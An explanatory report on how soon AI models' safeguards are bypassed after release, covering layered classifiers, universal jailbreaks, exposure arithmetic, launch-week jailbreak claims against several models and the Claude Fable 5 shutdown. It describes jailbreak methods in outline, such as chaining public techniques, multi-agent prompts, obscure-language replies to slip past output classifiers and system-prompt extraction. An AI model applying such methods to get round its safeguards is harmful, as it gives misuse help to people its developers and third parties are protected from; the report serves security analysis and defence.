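# The Vulnerable Period Between an AI Model's Release and the Hardening of Its Safeguards

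## What is the gap between release and hardening, and how is exposure measured?

A large language model is an AI system that produces text or computer code in reply to written requests, and newer ones can also carry out tasks on a computer. Developers try to stop people from using these models for purposes such as breaking into computer networks and making biological weapons. Safeguards are all the measures they use to do this, including training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, limiting access, monitoring use, and banning accounts. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards.

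Before releasing a model, developers have people attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. After release, a much larger group of people uses the model, and some of them find bypasses that the testers missed. When the developer learns of these bypasses, it strengthens the safeguards, which is called hardening. The time between release and hardening is a vulnerable period because the model is in general use and anyone who finds an unrepaired weakness can exploit it.

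The vulnerable period rarely has a clear end, because people keep finding bypasses after the first ones stop working. Its length in days also doesn't measure how many people tried to misuse the model or how often they succeeded. Exposure, the number of misuse attempts that succeed over a stated period, reflects both.

### How a hosted model works, and what guards it

Most people use the leading models as a hosted service. The model's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers stored on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests through an app, and programs send them through a software interface (an API). The model computes an answer on those servers, which return only the answer. Because every request passes through these servers, the developer can inspect, log, or block it, and can quickly change the rules for handling requests.

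In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with the kinds of safeguards they expected leading companies to use. These safeguards apply to a harmful request in roughly the following order. The user needs an account, and identity checks make it hard to open another after a ban. An input classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, blocks and logs those it classifies as harmful. Requests that pass go to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the request and answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it.

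The imaginary developer backs these up with slower layers of defense. It responds to repeated suspicious requests with a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. It also pays a bounty to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls low enough for an ordinary criminal to afford. It adds every jailbreak it learns of to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. Hardening is routine in this example, but the 24-hour interval is part of the invented case rather than a measurement from a real company.

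Developers use several layers of safeguards because the layers fail in different ways. Refusal training works only if the model recognises the request as harmful, and odd wording can hide that. An output classifier checks the answer itself, but it is usually a weaker system than the model it guards, and it may be unable to judge the answer if a user gets the model to reply in an obscure language or a code. Bans can't prevent a user from getting a first harmful answer, but they can prevent later ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, the AI company Anthropic calls this combination "defense in depth", a military phrase, and concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

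Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. Many requests are ambiguous. A person who asks for the security holes in a piece of code, for example, may want to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely to be harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A developer in a hurry can nearly always stop a new bypass by blocking many other requests too, so the speed of a fix means little without the number of legitimate users it affects.

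### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ enormously in how much they let a user do. The mildest kind in Anthropic's scheme only intrudes into the safety margin, meaning the user gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that was very unlikely to do harm. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. This is more serious if the behaviour is harmful, but an attacker whose project has twenty forbidden steps may need twenty such jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. Once one person discovers such a procedure, others can use it for their own requests.

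Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the answers they extracted were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes and an already public technique to jailbreak one system, but more than 7 hours and a new technique to jailbreak another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and the Institute often found models much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore of little use without also knowing how broad the jailbreak is, what subject it covers, and how much expert time it took.

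All of this assumes a hosted model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer has no account to ban and no logs to read, and the user can switch off any classifier that came with the download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that cheap, basic techniques also remove the trained refusals. The developer cannot patch copies on other people's machines, so the vulnerable period has no end date, whereas a good fix to a hosted model ends a bypass for every user on the same day. The Institute still argues for guarding the strongest hosted models because, although abilities get cheaper to reproduce every year, good safeguards give defenders time to prepare before everyone has those abilities.

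### The idea comes from software security

Schneier (2000), writing in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, called this kind of gap the "window of exposure" and divided it into five phases. First, the flaw exists but nobody knows of it. Second, a few people know, and the risk may be enormous or nonexistent, depending on who they are. Third, someone announces the flaw and the risk grows. Fourth, someone publishes a tool that automates the attack, and the number of people able to use the flaw rises sharply. Fifth, the vendor issues a patch, and the risk falls as people install it, though never quite to zero. Schneier pictured risk as a curve over time and described the goal as shrinking "the area under the curve", either by limiting the spread of knowledge about the flaw, which lowers the curve, or by patching sooner, which shortens it. He doubted that either would work well, because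 no single authority controls the size or shape of the window, and dozens or hundreds of windows overlap at any moment.

Three months later, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) added real intrusion data in *Windows of Vulnerability*, which described seven states in the life of a software flaw: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Birth comes when the faulty product goes into use. Scripting means packaging the attack, even as a detailed written recipe, so that people with little or no skill can run it. Death comes when too few vulnerable systems remain to matter. The first three states always come in order, but the others can follow in almost any order. Each computer also has a state: hardened when its owner has installed every security correction, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has got in.

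They then examined the three flaws with the most incidents in the files of the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University center that collects reports of attacks. The first was in phf, a small program that came with common web servers. Its discoverer published the details on 5 February 1996, and fixes followed within weeks. A script that automated the attack appeared in June. Intrusions did not rise sharply until August, six months after the fix was available, and they continued until November 1998. Flaws in a widely used mail server and in BIND, the software behind much of the internet's address system, followed the same pattern, except that attacks on BIND died down after about six months, probably because administrators maintained those machines better. In all three cases, a patch existed at least a month before the reported break-ins. Automation and owners' failure to install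 available patches drove the damage. The counts are rough, since only some victims reported attacks and people stop reporting an attack once it is familiar, but a delay of months is too large for underreporting to explain.

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh studied what happens after somebody finds a flaw. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) looked at the time before that. For 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, they compared the wait from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the wait from the first flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases, or 62%. Its median was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Security flaws therefore often departed from the pattern of ordinary bugs, which turn up fastest right after a release. The paper calls this early period a honeymoon, and it occurs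 when the software has the most unrepaired defects.

Clark and colleagues argue that the honeymoon exists because attackers have to learn a system before they can break it. Once they have, they find the next flaw more easily. Reused code shortens the honeymoon because attackers already know it, and 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions. Some releases get no honeymoon. Windows 7 was vulnerable on its first official day to viruses written for Windows XP. The researchers call these cases "less-than-zero days", and including them lowered the median honeymoon from 110 days to 83.

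### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The concept of scripting applies to AI almost unchanged. A jailbreak posted as text to copy and paste is a script, and the person who uses it doesn't need to know why it works. In software, the script usually came weeks or months after the vulnerability was discovered, whereas a jailbreak prompt can serve as a script as soon as someone discovers it.

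The honeymoon is much harder to carry over from software to AI models. An attacker facing a new operating system has to learn new code, but every chat model takes ordinary language as input, so people can start with tricks that worked on the last one. The 10-minute break at the UK AI Security Institute used a technique that was already public, which effectively makes it a less-than-zero day. A developer that has trained its safeguards against the known tricks may regain some time before the first break, but the software record is no basis for expecting 110 days.

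Software flaws and jailbreaks also differ in how they are repaired. The phf flaw existed because the programmers forgot to filter out the new-line character, and adding it to the filter fixed the flaw. A jailbreak has no comparable line of code to correct. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make an image-recognition system go wrong, and have made little progress. A developer can train a classifier to catch a reported jailbreak technique, but a close variant may still work. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend treating each such weakness as a class, with the particular techniques as separate entries under it. They also warn against overstating the contrast, because software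 has its own flaws that can't be fully fixed, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks. Much like AI developers, engineers respond to these by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and adding further layers of protection.

Fixes are easier to deliver to a hosted model than to conventional software, because a developer who hosts its own model changes it once. The long tails in the CERT data were machines whose owners never installed the patch, and the problem persists. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite evidence that a patch for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Open-weight models are harder to fix than conventional software, because they lack even this slow uptake of patches. The person running a copy may be someone the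 safeguards were meant to stop, who has no reason to install a patch.

The owner of an unpatched server is the likely victim of an attack and can protect himself, but when a customer misuses an AI model, the victim is a third party who may never have heard of the model and has no patch to install.

### Four clocks

"The time it took to fix the jailbreak" can refer to at least four different intervals, and an invented case shows how much they can differ. A company releases a model on day 0. On day 1 someone gets a jailbreak working and posts it on a forum. On day 5 a researcher reports it to the company. On day 8 the company has a new classifier in place and has checked that it blocks the technique. On day 20 an analyst going through old logs finds an account that had used the jailbreak for fraud on day 3.

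Time to first bypass is the time from release to the first working jailbreak of a stated severity. In this case it is one day. The definition has to include severity because someone will get almost any model to produce a mildly forbidden sentence within an hour of release.

A second clock measures how long the bypass works before the developer learns of it, which is four days in this example. This interval covers Schneier's second phase and part of his third, and it is the hardest one to put dates on. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh note that the original discovery is often unknowable, since the finder may never tell anyone. The date of a public report gives only the latest possible start.

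Time to fix runs from when the developer learns of the bypass to when someone has shown that a fix blocks it, which is three days in this example. It includes the checking because fixes can be incomplete. Even in conventional software, one study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

The fourth clock runs from the start of actual misuse to its detection, 17 days in the example, and is independent of the other three. A company can repair a bypass without ever learning who used it, or catch a user through unusual activity before it understands the technique. In the second case, detecting the misuse also stops the second clock. Schneier put most of his hope in detection because an alarm that detects attacks in progress works regardless of which flaw the attacker found.

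One stage between finding a flaw and fixing or exploiting it can speed up without the others changing. In 2026, with AI systems finding software flaws by themselves, the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled. Yet Lbath and colleagues, using a decade of public records, found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. Averages can hide quick cases, however. In one 2026 campaign against flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product, an attacker with hundreds of AI agents had code running on a victim's machine in under four hours.

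### Exposure as an area

Schneier's area under the curve becomes a number once the curve has units. Let a(t) be the number of misuse attempts per day at time t after release, and b(t) the share of them that succeed. Exposure over a period is then

X = ∫ a(t)·b(t) dt,

with the integral running from release to the end of the period. When both quantities stay constant for a stretch of days, the integral is plain multiplication: attempts per day, times the share that succeed, times the number of days.

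Suppose people make 1,000 misuse attempts a day on a new hosted model, and 2%, or 20 a day, succeed when no special technique is in circulation. A public bypass works from day 2 through day 8 and raises the success rate to 60%, or 600 a day. Exposure over the first 30 days is then 4,660 successful attempts: 20 on the first day, 4,200 (90% of the total) during the seven days of the bypass, and 440 over the remaining 22 days.

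| When the fix arrives | Days the bypass works | Exposure over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass ever appears | 0 | 600 |
| Day 2 | 1 | 20 + 600 + 560 = 1,180 |
| Day 8 | 7 | 20 + 4,200 + 440 = 4,660 |
| Day 15 | 14 | 20 + 8,400 + 300 = 8,720 |
| Not within the month | 29 | 20 + 17,400 = 17,420 |

Each day of delay in closing the bypass adds 580 successes. If the bypass turned up on day 10 and again lasted a week, the total would still be 4,660, so with steady traffic, finding the first bypass later doesn't by itself reduce the total. The total depends on how long the bypass stays open, which is the second clock plus the third. In the invented case above, the company could truthfully announce that it fixed the problem within three days of hearing about it. Those three days account for 1,800 of the 4,200 successes, and the other 2,400 came before anyone told the company.

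Small changes to the assumptions can change the result substantially. A narrow jailbreak that helps with only 5% of attempts raises the overall success rate to 4.9%, and the total for the month is 803. If the fix on day 8 leaves the success rate at 10% instead of 2%, the total is 6,420. Traffic is also never steady, and if news of the bypass doubles attempts while it works, the total is 8,860. Classifiers and retraining reduce b(t), while bans and access limits reduce a(t). A staged rollout is meant to keep a(t) small during the days when b(t) is most likely to jump.

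*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to software security, measuring risk as the number of times attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched. It multiplies the number of active attackers by the rate at which each one strikes, then integrates over the flaw's lifespan, which consists of the time until the defender discovers the flaw, the wait in a queue behind other flaws, and the time spent patching. In the main model, attackers attract more attackers, and the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which the repair queue clears. Otherwise the average is infinite, because the rare flaws that last a very long time draw enough attackers to dominate it. This result depends on the number of attackers being able to grow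 without limit, and it disappears in the second model, where interest fades. Even then, a developer's few slowest repairs may matter more than its typical one.

Cosandal and colleagues also prove that when a defender's rates of finding flaws and clearing the queue have a fixed total, the defender does best to split it evenly. If the two rates must add up to one per day, an even split means the average flaw lasts 2 + 2 = 4 days. With rates of 0.2 for finding and 0.8 for clearing, it lasts 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 days. The second case resembles a company that repairs flaws quickly but has no good way of hearing about jailbreaks.

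The approach's main weakness is that both a(t) and b(t) are hard to observe. A developer can count the requests its classifiers block, but it has to estimate how many harmful requests succeeded, since nothing blocked those. It can do this by red-teaming its own system or rechecking old logs with better tools. Like the CERT counts of the 1990s, any figure for exposure is likely to be a lower bound.

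### Why severity needs its own scale

X counts every success equally. A phishing email counts as much as a missing step in making a nerve agent, and so does an answer that the user could have got from an unguarded model or a library book. Two releases with an exposure of 4,660 can therefore differ in harm by any amount. The risk formula of Clymer and colleagues handles severity with a separate term, multiplying the expected number of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the expected damage from a success. One could include damage in X, but attempts and successes can in principle be counted, whereas damage per success is an expert judgement that may be wrong by a very wide margin. Combining them would give a figure that nobody can check. There is no settled scale for judging damage, though Anthropic and several other companies have begun to draft one.

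Attempts are also hard to compare because they are counted in different units. In X, an attempt is a request or a short exchange. For Clymer and colleagues, it is a project in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Four thousand successful requests could come from four thousand idle people or a handful of determined ones.

How long the harm takes to bring about also matters. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects, so a developer who could respond within one month was quick enough. The settings were illustrative, and they don't settle the case of harms that need only a few days or a few requests. A bypass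 that stays open from day 1 to day 8 may be only a nuisance if the harm takes a long time to carry out, but even the fix on day 2 comes too late if the harm is quick.

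## How soon after release are safeguards bypassed?

For several leading models, someone announced a jailbreak within two days of release. Although these announcements are easy to date, their claims are hard to check, and the jailbreaks often produced answers of little use to a criminal. Testers looking for broader and more dangerous jailbreaks have taken from ten minutes to most of a working day to find them, and a large automated search found nothing against some models.

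### Reports from launch week

xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later, the security firm NeuralTrust got it to write instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. NeuralTrust combined two existing techniques, one public since April 2024 and the other since 23 June 2025. The combination worked in 67% of attempts for the Molotov cocktail and, when NeuralTrust then tried other subjects, in 50% for making methamphetamine and 30% for toxins and chemical weapons. These figures come from NeuralTrust, and the story doesn't give the number of attempts. It also includes no comment from xAI and no chemist's assessment of whether the drug and toxin answers were correct.

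OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, according to a spokesperson. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. The security company NeuralTrust got instructions for making a Molotov cocktail in three messages, and Tenable, another security company, got a detailed recipe for one in four. OpenAI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the claims, saying that the company was continually improving its safeguards. The two firms' separate results are a kind of replication, though neither firm checked the other's work.

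The third group, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and scored it 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. Those scores were for the model without a safety-related system prompt, the standing instructions a business can give a model before customers use it. A basic safety prompt raised the scores to 43.4% and 57.1%. A launch-week headline that a model "failed" may therefore describe a setup that few customers of a finished product would encounter.

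Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on the model, and 11 worked on the first day (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The jailbreak that made headlines was a different one, which Anthropic says was not a real jailbreak. It preceded a US government order that took the model offline on 12 June.

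The evidence on xAI's Grok 4.5 is more systematic, but it doesn't date the first bypass. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports tests that the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran in the week of 13 July 2026. Of 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

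| Model | Released | Earliest report here | Reported by | What they got | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Two days after release | NeuralTrust | Molotov cocktail instructions; drug and toxin answers in some attempts | None in SecurityWeek's story |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Molotov cocktail instructions | OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it; two firms got similar results |
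| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same day | 0DIN | 11 known jailbreaks worked; Hall does not describe the answers | 0DIN's own count |
| Grok 4.5 | By mid-July 2026 | Week of 13 July | FAR.AI | Harmful answers about weapons and hacking | FAR.AI sent xAI the full transcripts |

As with software flaws, each date in the table is only the latest possible date of the first bypass.

Outsiders also have trouble checking these claims. Publishing a jailbreak is the most convincing way to prove it works, but doing so would give everyone a working attack, so responsible claimants withhold the details others need to repeat the test. The developer can repeat it if the claimant shares those details privately, as FAR.AI did, but the developer has an interest in playing the result down, while a company that sells security testing has an interest in playing it up. An independent body that sells neither models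 nor security testing could settle many of these disputes, but most launch-week claims have had no such review.

### Old jailbreaks against new models

0DIN runs the same exercise on each new model as soon as it is released, so its results allow some comparison between generations. Hall counts 130 working jailbreaks from the catalogue against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. The number fell by 30% and then by 88%. These jailbreaks are the nearest AI equivalent of the less-than-zero days that Clark and colleagues found in ordinary software.

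The last of the three counts, 11, is the least certain. Hall calls it a minimum, and writes both that 0DIN completed its run before Anthropic suspended access and that the suspension cut the testing short. If 0DIN did try the whole catalogue, the comparison with 91 is fair, and the count omits the new techniques that researchers would have tried on Fable 5 over the following weeks. If it didn't, part of the drop comes from attacks that nobody had time to try.

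Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue either, so the counts can't be turned into percentages, and doesn't sort the jailbreaks by how much harm they would allow. Eleven techniques that only get a model to tell rude jokes would be less serious than one that gets it to help make nerve agents. The article also advertises 0DIN's scanner, a product for testing models against known attacks, and argues that such testing is essential. 0DIN therefore has a commercial reason to stress that every model has weaknesses. It has less reason to invent a trend that flatters Anthropic, so the direction of the change is probably right even if its size isn't.

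A fall in the number of old jailbreaks that work could still overstate progress, because developers can see published techniques and train against them. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they built new attacks from the underlying mechanisms. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and experts assembled another 500 from blocks they expected to work.

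Of the random attacks, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) were for Gemini, although the experts had not tuned their attacks to either model. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also estimated the cost of its random search in dollars. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit's summary of the work, gives a figure of more than $14,000 for the two models that withstood the search. For hacking alone, the figure for Grok was $24. These estimates cover the search costs for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the cost of building it, and they are not prices at which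 anyone is selling jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's results seem hard to reconcile with 0DIN's. Timm and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak, although 0DIN had counted 91 working jailbreaks for it. The most likely explanation is that the two groups counted different things. FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of the most heavily guarded subjects. Hall states no such threshold, so 0DIN's total could include jailbreaks that got only a few forbidden answers on a lightly guarded subject, which FAR.AI would not count. Fable 5's safeguards may also have changed between the tests. 0DIN tested the model in June, and FAR.AI tested it after Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with the disputed jailbreak addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

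Finding no successes in 1,000 random draws also doesn't rule out working jailbreaks. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use for their error bars, gives a range for the true success rate of zero to about 0.4%. In a pool of 100 million combinations, a rate of 0.4% would mean 400,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

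FAR.AI's toolkit also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. However, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* together report that experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke the model's safeguards against hacking requests in about six hours.

Newer models aren't always better guarded. In FAR.AI's expert tests, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse on the other four subjects. xAI's safeguards may have improved since. The later Grok 4.7 ranks third in the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* of F5, a company that sells security products, with 93.31 points to the leader's 98. But F5 uses its own tests and scoring, so its results aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's.

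### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts must work to find a universal jailbreak. In its two tests on biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for the other, a difference of about 40 times. Because the tests compare only two selected systems, they can't be used to estimate how fast the whole industry is improving.

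The differences between models released at about the same time are nearly as large. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, gave rough figures. One model took about 5 hours to break for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours, a tenfold difference. The Institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models took very little time to break, and users can share copies with the refusals removed, called uncensored derivatives.

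How well a model resists attack depends mostly on how much work the company puts into its safeguards and which subjects that work covers. The Institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. Models' scores on a test of difficult science questions explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). This is consistent with security ratings from F5, where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranks fourth of 31 models on capability but 24th on security. A company that releases a much more capable model therefore can't count on it having better safeguards.

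This uneven effort explains much of why GPT-5's first day looked embarrassing. According to OpenAI, the Institute began attacking the model's safeguards against biological misuse in May, three months before the launch. The jailbreaks that NeuralTrust and Tenable announced in August produced a recipe for a petrol bomb. A model can take hours to break on biological misuse but minutes on petrol bombs, and Davies gives this as a reason that company documents and social media posts leave such different impressions of the same model.

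Expert hours are a better measure of the strength of safeguards than the date of the first announcement because they count the effort involved, but Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". It depends on what the testers already know, so a team that has just invented a powerful technique will break the next model faster even if that model is no weaker than the last. Davies adds that attackers have become more sophisticated every time defenders have made progress, so an hour of red-teaming in 2026 may achieve more than an hour did in 2024. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff. It also warns that the 10-minute and 7-hour tests measured whether the model complied, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

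### Calendar days, working hours and counts

The figures of two days in July 2025, one day in August 2025 and a few hours in June 2026 can't be compared as one series, because the launch-week reports give calendar time, which depends on when somebody starts. The system that took the Institute's expert a little over 7 hours would have been bypassed on launch day if the expert had started that morning, but it would have lasted a month if nobody with that skill had tried for a month. A firm that announces a jailbreak 24 hours after release may have spent 20 minutes on it, or had ten people working through the night.

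0DIN counts the old attacks that a developer had not blocked by launch day, so its figures don't measure time. They also don't show severity, and one surviving universal jailbreak could do more damage than a hundred narrow ones. FAR.AI's dollar figures are the closest to the Institute's expert hours, since both estimate an attacker's effort, but FAR.AI estimates the cost of random guessing by a machine rather than the time needed by a skilled person who learns from each failure. GPT-5.5 did well on FAR.AI's measure but withstood less than a working day of expert effort on the Institute's.

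None of these measures is enough on its own to determine exposure. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak affects when the success rate jumps, but how high the rate rises and how long it stays there depend on how widely the technique spreads and how soon the developer blocks it.

### Does every model fall on the first day?

People who follow AI security often say that every model is jailbroken on the day it comes out. This is close to true if any forbidden answer counts, and the reason is largely arithmetic. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, and people make 50,000 attempts on the first day. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

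(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%.

A less popular model with the same safeguards that faces only 1,000 attempts in a day has about a 90% chance of not being bypassed that day. The time to first bypass therefore depends on how many people are trying as well as on the quality of the safeguards. Real attempts are not independent, since many people copy the same trick and fail in the same way, while good attackers learn as they go. Accounting for this would change the numbers, but a famous model would still tend to be bypassed sooner than an obscure one with the same weaknesses.

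The claim is much harder to support for a universal jailbreak on a heavily guarded subject. Neither the Grok 4 report nor the GPT-5 reports established one. The best support comes from the Institute, which found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But that report covers systems released up to October 2025, the Institute's staff are unusually good at finding jailbreaks, and the Institute often works with the developer to fix what it finds. Its results are strong evidence that such jailbreaks existed, but they don't show that any outsider had one on launch day.

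Selective reporting also makes safeguards look weaker than they are. A security firm that breaks a new flagship model in its first week gets press coverage, while one that tries and fails has nothing to announce. Counts of announcements therefore omit an unknown number of failures. FAR.AI's study is valuable partly because it reports failures too. Four of the seven models that Timm and colleagues discuss yielded no universal jailbreaks. Unreported successes can also make safeguards look stronger than they are, since criminals have no reason to publicise a jailbreak that works.

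Two security firms demonstrated launch-week jailbreaks by getting models to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. The example is convenient because people recognise the request as forbidden and can easily see that the model has answered it. But the recipe has been public for generations, so the result shows that a model's refusals can fail while adding almost nothing to what a would-be arsonist could already do. NeuralTrust's lower success rates with Grok 4 on methamphetamine and toxins suggest that a technique that works on an easy subject may work less well on a harder one, although it is hard to know how reliable those rates are without the number of attempts.

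OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, give some idea of how a newer model's safeguards might hold up on the first day. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 59% of the time. OpenAI tests resistance to repeated attempts separately, giving an attacker a fixed number of attempts and passing the model only if it withstands them all.

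OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests attack the model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards in the finished product, so the 8.5% is not the failure rate a user would encounter. The gap between Astra and its predecessors may also be narrower than it looks, because automated attackers wrote the system card's fixed set of test prompts specifically to break GPT models, and OpenAI says lower scores for the earlier ones are to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which reduces the chance that the model had simply learned the test.

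For some of the newest models, it is no longer obvious which day counts as the release date. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 for trusted cyber defenders only, and said it would open the model to everyone after improving its safeguards, according to Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026). A jailbreak found in the first week of either restricted or general access would count as an early bypass, but far fewer people could have used one found during restricted access.

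## What happened in the first weeks of Claude Fable 5?

Claude Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than four days when a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict it. Anthropic brought the model back in July with a stricter classifier, then loosened its safeguards over the rest of the summer. Anthropic, officials and outside experts disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and some of the experts said it was not a jailbreak.

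### From launch to shutdown and back

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the full set of safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders who already had access to its predecessor. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

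Before the launch, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about hacking, even when the tester added 30 public jailbreak techniques. 0DIN's 11 working jailbreaks are hard to reconcile with this result unless they worked on other subjects. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports, citing the model's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

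A day after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that prompts using several AI agents had jailbroken the model. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed no jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Schneier (2026) was unimpressed by the safeguards and wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got round the restriction on cyberattacks within days. The screenshots can't resolve this disagreement because they don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

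Hall blames Pliny's post for the shutdown that followed, but Anthropic and the news reports trace it to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had been stress-testing the new model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

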